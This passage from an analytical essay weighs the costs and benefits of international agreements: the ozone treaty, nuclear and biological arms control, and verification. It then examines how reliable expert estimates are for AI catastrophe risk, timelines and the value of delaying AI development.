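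*What would have happened to the ozone layer...* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young and colleagues, 2021) added the effect of ultraviolet light on plants. Damaged plants would have absorbed less carbon dioxide, warming the world by a further 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius by 2100. Neither of the earlier cost-benefit studies counted this warming.

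These simulations are good evidence that continued growth in emissions would have been disastrous, but they assume that emissions would have kept growing. Over 80 years, emissions increase almost elevenfold if they grow at 3 percent a year, fivefold at 2 percent, and little more than twofold at 1 percent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that use might have grown more slowly than they assumed, and that their baseline excludes any action countries might have taken without the treaty. They call their projection for carbon tetrachloride a maximum because governments were already restricting it as a poison.

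EPA tested several milder baselines. It had assumed that CFC use would grow by about 4 percent a year until 2000 and 2.5 percent a year until 2050, and then level off. Lowering the growth rate before 2000 to 3.4 percent reduced the value of the deaths avoided by only 11 percent. Assuming that ozone loss could never exceed 30 percent reduced that value by 43 percent. Assuming that better medicine would cut death rates among people aged 35 and over by three-quarters by 2100 reduced it by 68 percent, to $1,110 billion, which is still about 50 times the cost.

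### Would countries have cut anyway?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler questioned the baseline more directly in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). Before the treaty took effect, many countries had already cut their CFC emissions by more than it required. The treaty may therefore have formalized cuts that governments were already willing to make.

Sunstein accepts the facts but doubts that all those cuts were independent of the treaty. Governments made some of them while negotiating it or preparing to comply. The talks spread information about the danger and about substitutes, and American producers had more reason to develop substitutes if they could expect a worldwide market. European governments wanted only a freeze in 1987, and poorer countries wanted to be paid for making cuts.

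Early cuts can also be misleading because the easiest ones come first. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 at little cost, but refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. Countries do not seem to have been giving up CFCs on their own, since production in 1986 and 1987 grew faster than EPA had expected, which led it to raise its growth forecast for 1987 to 1992.

Still, some restraint without a treaty was likely, and EPA's figures make it possible to recalculate the ratio with that restraint in the baseline. Suppose the world would have frozen CFC use anyway, as the Europeans proposed. The treaty then gets credit only for what it added to a freeze:

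| Baseline | Discount rate and value per death | Added benefit to Americans | Added cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2%, $3 million | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |
| United States cuts alone | 2%, $3 million | $2,202 billion | None | No added cost |
| Worldwide freeze | 2%, $3 million | $261 billion | $14 billion | 19 |
| No controls | 6%, $2 million | $36 billion | $5 billion | 7 |
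| Worldwide freeze | 6%, $2 million | $5 billion | $4 billion | About 1.3 |

The last two rows count only avoided deaths, and rounding makes the final ratio very approximate. Under those assumptions, the treaty roughly broke even for the United States. But a milder baseline does not always lower the ratio. If the United States would have made the same cuts alone, the treaty produced fewer of the benefits but added nothing to American costs.

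Smith and colleagues also compared the treaty with a baseline in which the world acted 20 years later. Against that baseline, the treaty prevented as many as 198,000 deaths, 34 million cataracts and 8 million skin cancers. The skin cancer figure is 39 percent of the one in their main estimate. If the monetary benefits shrank in the same proportion, they would be $178 billion. Delaying all the costs by 20 years would have saved about $146 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. On these assumptions, the monetary benefits of acting early were about 1.2 times the cost, not counting the health benefits.

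### Keeping countries in, and catching a violation

By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the treaty and worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out costly and reduced the danger that factories would move abroad, a worry that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had raised.

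Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals could wait ten years before cutting their use. A fund, initially of $400 million, helped them pay for new equipment and technology. Smith and colleagues estimated that these countries would bear $73 billion of the worldwide cost after repayments from the fund. Without the delay and the fund, many of them might not have joined the treaty.

The best-known violation came to light in 2018. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had been reporting almost no production. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities stepped up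 inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

The gas could be detected in the air thousands of kilometres from the factories, so inspectors did not have to find the factories first. Scientists still took about six years to report the increase. The treaty could withstand this delay because ozone damage builds up slowly, and a few years of illegal production could set back the recovery but not undo it.

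### Why this sum was easier than most

Doctors already knew how skin cancer varied with exposure to sunlight, and by 1971 researchers had estimated that a 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year. EPA could therefore estimate how many illnesses and deaths a given tonnage of CFCs would cause, though with wide margins of error.

Substitutes also cost less than early estimates suggested. Smith and colleagues found that replacing CFCs in spray cans saved $5 billion worldwide, because the new propellants were cheaper. Some electronics companies found cleaning methods that needed much less solvent. Refrigeration and air-conditioning were the expensive part, at $95 billion.

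Controls on production needed to cover only a few companies. The EPA expected to monitor five American CFC producers and about ten importers, although tens of thousands of businesses used the chemicals. The producers resisted controls at first, and a DuPont executive told senators that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". By 1986 the producers had made progress on substitutes they could sell, and DuPont supported an international limit.

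Sunstein compares this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Prominent studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it returned, even if every party complied, and the country never ratified it. He thinks this difference in costs and benefits largely explains why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and Kyoto struggled. In a reply that the *Environmental Law Reporter* summarised alongside Sunstein's article in 2008, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down important differences between ozone depletion and climate change. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method for such decisions.

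## Arms control: what was saved, what it cost and what it prevented

Nobody has produced a full cost-benefit account of arms control like the ones for the ozone treaty. Its main benefits are wars that did not happen and weapons that countries did not build, and both are hard to count from the historical record. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow has been either 1 percent or 0.5 percent since the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. The chance of 77 years without such a war is 46 percent at the higher risk and 68 percent at the lower one. A treaty that halved the risk would have been enormously valuable, but the absence of war would be only weak evidence that it had done so.

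Governments also want different things from these treaties. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that pursuing any of them can make war less likely. A limit that hurts one side's forces more than the other's gives one country an advantage at its rival's expense, so in a worldwide total that advantage matters only if it changes the chance of war.

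Analysts have instead measured parts of the account, mainly budgets and the behaviour of countries that joined.

### What inspections cost in 1990

The best official figures on cost come from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). The office, which advises the US Congress on spending, priced five accords that were close to completion. Its costs cover on-site inspections and the destruction of banned equipment, in 1990 dollars:

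| Accords | One-time cost to the US | Cost per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) and CFE (conventional forces in Europe) | $515 million to $2.6 billion | $125–490 million | At least $9 billion |
| Two treaties limiting nuclear tests | $85–200 million | $50–100 million | None |
| Chemical weapons agreement | $45–220 million | $15–70 million | About $200 million |
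| All five | $645 million to $3 billion | $190–660 million | About $9.2 billion |

The savings depend on the United States retiring older missiles, bombers and submarines and bringing more than 80,000 military personnel home from Europe. Spread over ten years, the highest estimates of the one-time costs add up to about $1 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the savings.

The main weakness of this analysis is its baseline, as it was for ozone. The Soviet threat was already receding in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office conceded that some or all of the American cuts might have happened without treaties. It also thought that the Soviet Union was unlikely to scrap its heaviest missiles or thousands of tanks unless a treaty required it, and that the United States might not have cut its own forces without that assurance. Even at the highest cost estimates, the treaties needed to cause only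 about 10 percent of the savings to pay for themselves.

The estimates leave out satellites, which could change that result, because their costs were secret and the United States already used them for other intelligence work. Some senators wanted more satellites to check treaties, which would have meant buying one to three a year indefinitely. At about $1.5 billion each, three a year would have raised the total cost to $5.5 billion. To break even, the treaties would then have had to cause about 60 percent of the savings. The office thought such a large purchase unlikely.

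Ratifying the U.S.-Soviet nuclear test treaties added expensive verification but changed little else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991), the two countries had already kept their underground tests below 150 kilotons for 15 years with no formal policing. The benefit of ratification was greater confidence that the other side was complying, which no budget office can price.

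Inspection costs more as it covers more sites and countries. A worldwide ban on chemical weapons would involve three to five times as many chemical factories as the American–Soviet agreement, and the budget office expected it to cost the United States no more than about $500 million a year. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether civilian nuclear material goes into weapons, have cost less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied them in more than 180 countries in the early 2020s for roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget. By comparison, the world's armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016.

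### The end of New START

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated what it would cost the Defense Department to return to the limits of earlier treaties if this one lapsed. In billions of 2020 dollars:

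| Size of the US force | Method | Extra one-time cost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 warheads | Keep to existing plans | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000–3,500 warheads | Put more warheads on each missile | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3,000 warheads | Buy more missiles, submarines and bombers | 114–172 | 3–8 |
| 6,000 warheads | Load more warheads and buy some new missiles, submarines and bombers | 88–149 | 4–10 |
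| 6,000 warheads | Rely mainly on buying more missiles, submarines and bombers | 410–439 | 24–28 |

For comparison, the department already planned to spend about $240 billion to produce new missiles, submarines and bombers. The table leaves out the Energy Department's cost of making warheads and the cost of any new bases, so a large expansion would probably cost more than it shows.

The United States might have stayed at 1,550 warheads without the treaty, so these figures can't be read as the treaty's savings. The office did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. If ending the treaty had a 10 percent chance of leading to the $172 billion expansion and otherwise changed nothing, keeping it would have saved an expected $17 billion in one-time costs. If the United States would only have loaded more warheads onto existing missiles, keeping the treaty would have saved almost nothing, although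 it could still have prevented the number of warheads from doubling.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

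On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and no plan to negotiate reductions. China has consistently refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which falls far short of an agreement on what they should be.

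Ten months without limits provide little evidence of what the treaty was worth. The Congressional Budget Office expected that additional missiles, submarines and bombers would probably not be ready before the late 2030s. Either country could load spare warheads much sooner, but inspectors no longer visit to count them.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, offers better evidence because nearly two hundred countries have had to decide whether to seek nuclear weapons. All members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

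That record could look just as good even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose, for example, that 90 countries with no interest in the bomb signed, and that three of the ten that stayed out tried to build one. The rate of attempts would be 0 percent among members and 30 percent among outsiders, though the treaty had changed no country's decision. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all built nuclear weapons, never joined.

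Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in the model, including in their likelihood of joining, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a reduction of about five-sixths.

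CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The matching works only if the model captures how much a government wants nuclear weapons, and governments that want them have strong reason to hide it. The data don't distinguish members that never wanted nuclear weapons from those that did but joined under pressure from allies, or from those where a new leader regretted a predecessor's signature but thought expelling the inspectors would be too conspicuous. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of them can change a result. Of 13 earlier studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

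Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Smaller differences could still shrink the estimated effect. If half the gap came from differences the model missed, membership would lower the yearly probability by about 2.8 points instead of 5.5. Multiplying either figure by the number of members would also be wrong, since most members would probably never have tried.

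The same problem would affect any early evaluation of an AI treaty. If a hundred countries without advanced laboratories signed and then built no superintelligence, their record would not show how the treaty affected the few countries that could build it.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to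 Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

How much such a breach subtracts from a treaty's expected value depends on what the honest side gave up. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units to a country if its rival complies, and there is an even chance that the rival cheats:

- If cheating only returns the country to where it would have been without a treaty, the expected value is +5.
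- If cheating leaves the country 10 units worse off than with no treaty, the expected value is 0.
- If cheating leaves it 20 units worse off, the expected value is −5.

The United States was probably near the top of that list. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty required the country to give up little more. Other members also complied, which had some value whatever the Soviet Union did. A country that halted its leading AI laboratories because it trusted a rival to honor an agreement could be much nearer the bottom.

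In the −5 case, inspections that raised the chance of compliance from 50 to 80 percent would raise the treaty's value to +4, so they would be worth up to 9 units. But inspections help only if somebody acts on the findings. The United States publicly questioned the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980 but stayed in the convention. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that this is typical, and that the United States is reluctant to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, a breach does more damage than a calculation that assumes a prompt response would suggest. After Sverdlovsk, though, the United States would have gained little by building germ weapons again.

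Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets.

### What else the inspectors would see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this objection explains much of the history of arms control. An arms race is wasteful, so two rivals should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation for why they fail is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove its rival's fear by opening its territory to inspection, so they try to explain why it refuses.

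In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. Leaving out discounting within a single period, the first state will keep its promise if

**[a + d(1 − a)] × S ≥ a × G − k**

Here a is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the incentive to cheat.

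Faster weapons programmes need far closer inspection. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitoring must then catch at least 33 percent of failed efforts if a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and at least 88 percent if the chance is 20 percent.

More thorough inspections also reveal the rival's weaknesses to the inspecting state. Beyond some level of openness, that state would gain more from exploiting this knowledge, by attacking or building up its own forces, than from keeping the deal. If that level is reached at a 60 percent detection rate, an agreement is possible for the slower programme at any detection rate between 33 and 60 percent, but impossible for the faster one. Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could make inspections as thorough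 as necessary.

Coe and Vaynman treat the inspectors' budget as negligible, which fits the 1990 estimates. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the deal fails once adequate monitoring becomes too expensive.

The conflict was stronger in some of their cases than in others. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot ships that took years to build in open yards. They failed to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Checking compliance would have required inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's military stocks had fallen.

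Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

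Limiting what inspections reveal can ease this conflict. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty used a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

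Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, not the share that better inspection methods would have prevented. But in the documents, officials repeatedly weigh exposure against verification, which makes the explanation hard to dismiss. Domestic politics also matters. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

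An AI agreement would raise both the battleship problem and the aircraft problem. A very large data centre is difficult to hide, but finding out whether its chips are training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers would bring inspectors close to model weights, commercial secrets and perhaps military work. A device that, like the missile sensor, revealed only what inspectors needed to know would make a deal much easier to accept.

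### How small a cut in war risk would pay for inspection

The highest estimate for the five accords, about $1 billion a year in 1990, is roughly $2.5 billion in today's money. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans. At the $10 million per life used earlier, the loss is $1,000 trillion. Inspection then repays its cost if

**yearly fall in the probability of war > $2.5 billion / $1,000 trillion**

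which is 1 in 400,000, or 0.00025 percentage points. If the risk started at 1 percent a year, it would have to fall only to 0.99975 percent. Less favourable inputs raise the break-even value, but it stays small:

| Inputs | Yearly fall in war risk needed |
|---|---|
| 100 million American deaths, $2.5 billion a year | 1 in 400,000 |
| Three extra satellites a year as well | About 1 in 73,000 |
| 10 million deaths | 1 in 40,000 |
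| 1 million deaths | 1 in 4,000 |

This leaves out the budget savings, which could justify the accords even if they did nothing to prevent war. The net saving of about $8 billion a year in 1990 is worth about $20 billion today. But if smaller forces deterred enemies less and so raised the yearly risk of war by 0.002 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the whole saving. Even the most expensive expansion in the 2020 estimates, spread over 30 years, would be worth buying if it lowered the yearly risk by about 0.005 points. An expansion that raised the risk by that much would do net harm even if it were free.

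Nobody can measure changes that small, so disputes about arms control are mostly about whether a treaty makes war more or less likely. The inspection budget would matter even less for AI. At the earlier figure of $33 trillion per percentage point of extinction risk, inspections at $2.5 billion a year would need to cut the risk by less than a ten-thousandth of a point annually to pay for themselves. The harm from exposed secrets or an undetected breach could be far larger than the budget, and none of these budget estimates includes it.

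## Where the probabilities come from and how far they move the answer

Nobody can measure a small change in the risk of nuclear war, and calculations about AI agreements face the same problem. These calculations share four inputs: the probability of catastrophe, the time left before AI becomes dangerous, the speed at which safety research reduces the danger, and the effect of policy. Researchers have surveyed experts repeatedly about the first two but very rarely about the effect of policy. The yearly fall in risk from a delay is almost always an assumption.

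### How likely is a catastrophe?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, they estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Using the mean instead of the median would therefore roughly triple P₀ without any new evidence.

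Other surveys asked about different events:

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
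| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same event | 2% |

(Superforecasters are people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests.) The second row describes one way the event in the first row could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions to researchers at random, which makes the wording a likely cause. Wording mattered far more in an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower in the form "1 in X".

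The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. In its slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gives only a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. Gan's calculations, by contrast, start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff. Part of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined, since people could lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying.

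Killing a tenth of humanity is also much easier than killing everyone. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe on that scale a 12 percent chance by 2100, four times their estimate for extinction. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent estimate corresponds to an extinction risk of about 2.5 percent.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, its audience gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), though some are for extinction and others for permanent disempowerment.

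The tournament's forecasts also help check Binder's calculation of the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival, which depends on the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that the experts put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent. If AI accounts for half of that, the other causes add up to about 0.04 percent a year, less than half the 0.1 percent used earlier. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay then grows from 29 to about 38 years.

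### How much time is left?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

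Six months later, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The panel answered before this evidence appeared, but new evidence alone can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years.

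Forecasts of dates also depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about two nearly identical events. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date they gave for even odds of machines doing the same for every occupation was 2116.

Plan A, in which the two governments reach their deal in 2029, shows why the date matters. If the November forecast is right, AI will already have taken over AI research by then, and the monitoring equipment will probably arrive too late. If the panel's median is right, the deal will come two decades early, and governments will have to maintain it through many changes of leadership before the most dangerous systems exist.

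### What would policy or delay achieve?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to surveying the effect of policy. The 272 experts surveyed gave estimates over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. They compared business as usual with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. On average, they put the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 17 percent under business as usual and 9 percent with the mitigations. For competitive dynamics, the danger that rivals release unsafe systems in a race, the average fell from 17 to 7 percent.

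These reductions are large, but they are weak evidence about the effect of an international agreement. The survey did not specify the policies, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different ones. A "catastrophe" could also be as small as a financial loss of $100 billion. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that ordinary cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $93 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid.

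The panel's figures put the risk by 2100 8 percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress, which is about 2 points of extinction risk by the four-to-one ratio above. The rough economic measure requires a reduction of 0.5 to 1 point for each year of delay, so 2 points would justify a delay of two to four years. A treaty that slowed progress could reduce risk by less than this, because anyone who broke it could still build dangerous systems, whereas technical obstacles would put those systems out of everyone's reach. It could also reduce risk by more, if researchers used the time well.

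Grace and colleagues did ask about a change of speed that would affect everyone equally, as a perfectly kept agreement would. They asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35 percent preferred slower progress while 39 percent preferred faster progress. The answers reflect both risks and benefits, so they cannot be used to estimate a yearly fall in risk, but they show that AI researchers disagree even about whether to speed up or slow down.

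Modellers supply their own numbers for the yearly fall. Gan labels every input in the model of racing laboratories as a target from the AI Futures Project's worked example, an assumption, or a value fitted to match the others, and none comes from a survey. The rate of safety progress is a fitted value and rests on the project's judgement of what strict regulation would achieve. That judgement also underlies Gan's US–China model and the earlier comparison of domestic rules with Plan A. If it is wrong, all three results are wrong, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Growiec and Prettner divide the probability of AI doom into four components and know of no expert estimates for any of them.

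### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids. Neither kind of evidence exists for extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much, because it takes hundreds of comparable cases to tell whether someone who says 1 percent should have said 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. That would rule out a ten-year pause but might allow better security at AI companies.

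The survey results and the AI Futures Project's recent record support much of this criticism. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. By November, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance. Forecasters can do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, but forecasting test scores one year ahead is much easier than forecasting whether humanity will survive.

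One reply is that governments must decide anyway, and each decision implies an estimate, which is no more reliable when left unstated. A government that rejects a year's delay on economic grounds, for example, is acting as if the delay would lower extinction risk by less than the break-even value of about 0.6 percentage points.

A second reply is to calculate break-even values, which require only judging whether the true figure is above or below a threshold. If plausible estimates fall on both sides, the calculation cannot settle the question, but it can show which input most needs study.

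### Precaution instead of expected value

Some lawyers favour acting without waiting for a reliable probability. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing action against a serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the principle is part of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They concede that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed.

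The principle is a much stronger argument for states doing something than for any particular action. An agreement could itself cause irreversible harm if it led to lasting tyranny or a permanent ban on life-saving technology. Precaution against those harms would count against the agreement.

A more exact rule is minimax regret, which selects the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose an agreement costs 20 units and, if AI is dangerous, prevents a catastrophe that would destroy 1,000. Signing when AI is safe wastes 20 units, while refusing when AI is dangerous loses a net 980, so the rule favours signing. Expected value favours signing only if the chance that AI is dangerous exceeds 2 percent. Minimax regret favours it whether that chance is one in two or one in a billion, and so would justify expensive treaties against almost any imaginable disaster.

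Safety regulators often compromise by setting a maximum tolerable risk. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many frameworks. The experts put 18 of 24 AI risks at or above that level under business as usual. Applying a maximum still requires a probability, but only a rough one. However, this approach ignores the cost of reducing the risk, which could be small for an audit and enormous for a halt.

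### Changing one input, or all of them

The simplest way to test a calculation is to change one input at a time. This shows which input matters most, but it can miss failures that occur only when two inputs change together. Suppose again that an agreement costs 20 units and a catastrophe destroys 1,000. If the risk is about 10 percent and the agreement removes about 30 percent of it, the benefit is 30 units. Lowering either the risk to 7 percent or the share removed to 21 percent reduces the benefit to 21, which is still more than the agreement costs. Lowering both reduces the benefit to 14.7, which is less than the cost.

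Drawing all the inputs at random, thousands of times, would reveal this failure. But the result depends on how the inputs are related. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 7 or 13 percent, and the share removed is equally likely to be 21 or 39 percent:

| Relation between the inputs | Possible benefits | Average benefit | Chance that the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 14.7, 27.3, 27.3 or 50.7 | 30.0 | 25% |
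| High risk goes with a small share removed | 27.3 | 27.3 | 0% |
| High risk goes with a large share removed | 14.7 or 50.7 | 32.7 | 50% |

The second row applies if AI is dangerous mainly because alignment is hard, so extra time achieves little. The third applies if most of the danger comes from haste, so extra time achieves more. Drawing the inputs independently assumes that the level of danger is unrelated to how much extra time helps.

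The inputs are probably correlated in reality. The 2026 panel gave a much higher risk when progress was rapid, so a simulation should pair early arrival dates with high risks more often than with low ones. The results also depend on the range chosen for each input. Jones's simulations of safety spending excluded extinction risks above 2 percent, so the finding that spending nothing was often best depends as much on that limit as on the facts about AI.

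Lifland and colleagues run their model with many combinations of inputs and keep only the runs that match the observed 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining runs give a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. If the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moves later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than the first filter alone. Filtering preserves the relations between inputs that the evidence supports, but it cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. Estimates of catastrophe cannot be filtered in a comparable way, because no catastrophe has happened.

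In Gan's US–China model, a two-month delay in restarting development shortens the agreement, but halving the cost of monitoring more than makes up for it. With both changes, the agreement holds for 25.4 months instead of the original 18.9.

### The calculations side by side

Each break-even value below assumes the other inputs from its own example:

| Calculation | Input that reverses the result | Break-even value | Range of opinion |
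|---|---|---|---|
| Race between two teams (Armstrong and colleagues) | Weight of skill against recklessness | 2, above which ignorant teams take no risks | No estimates |
| Two firms at a safe pace (Fudenberg and Koh) | Effective hazard | 0.5 in the model's units | No estimates |
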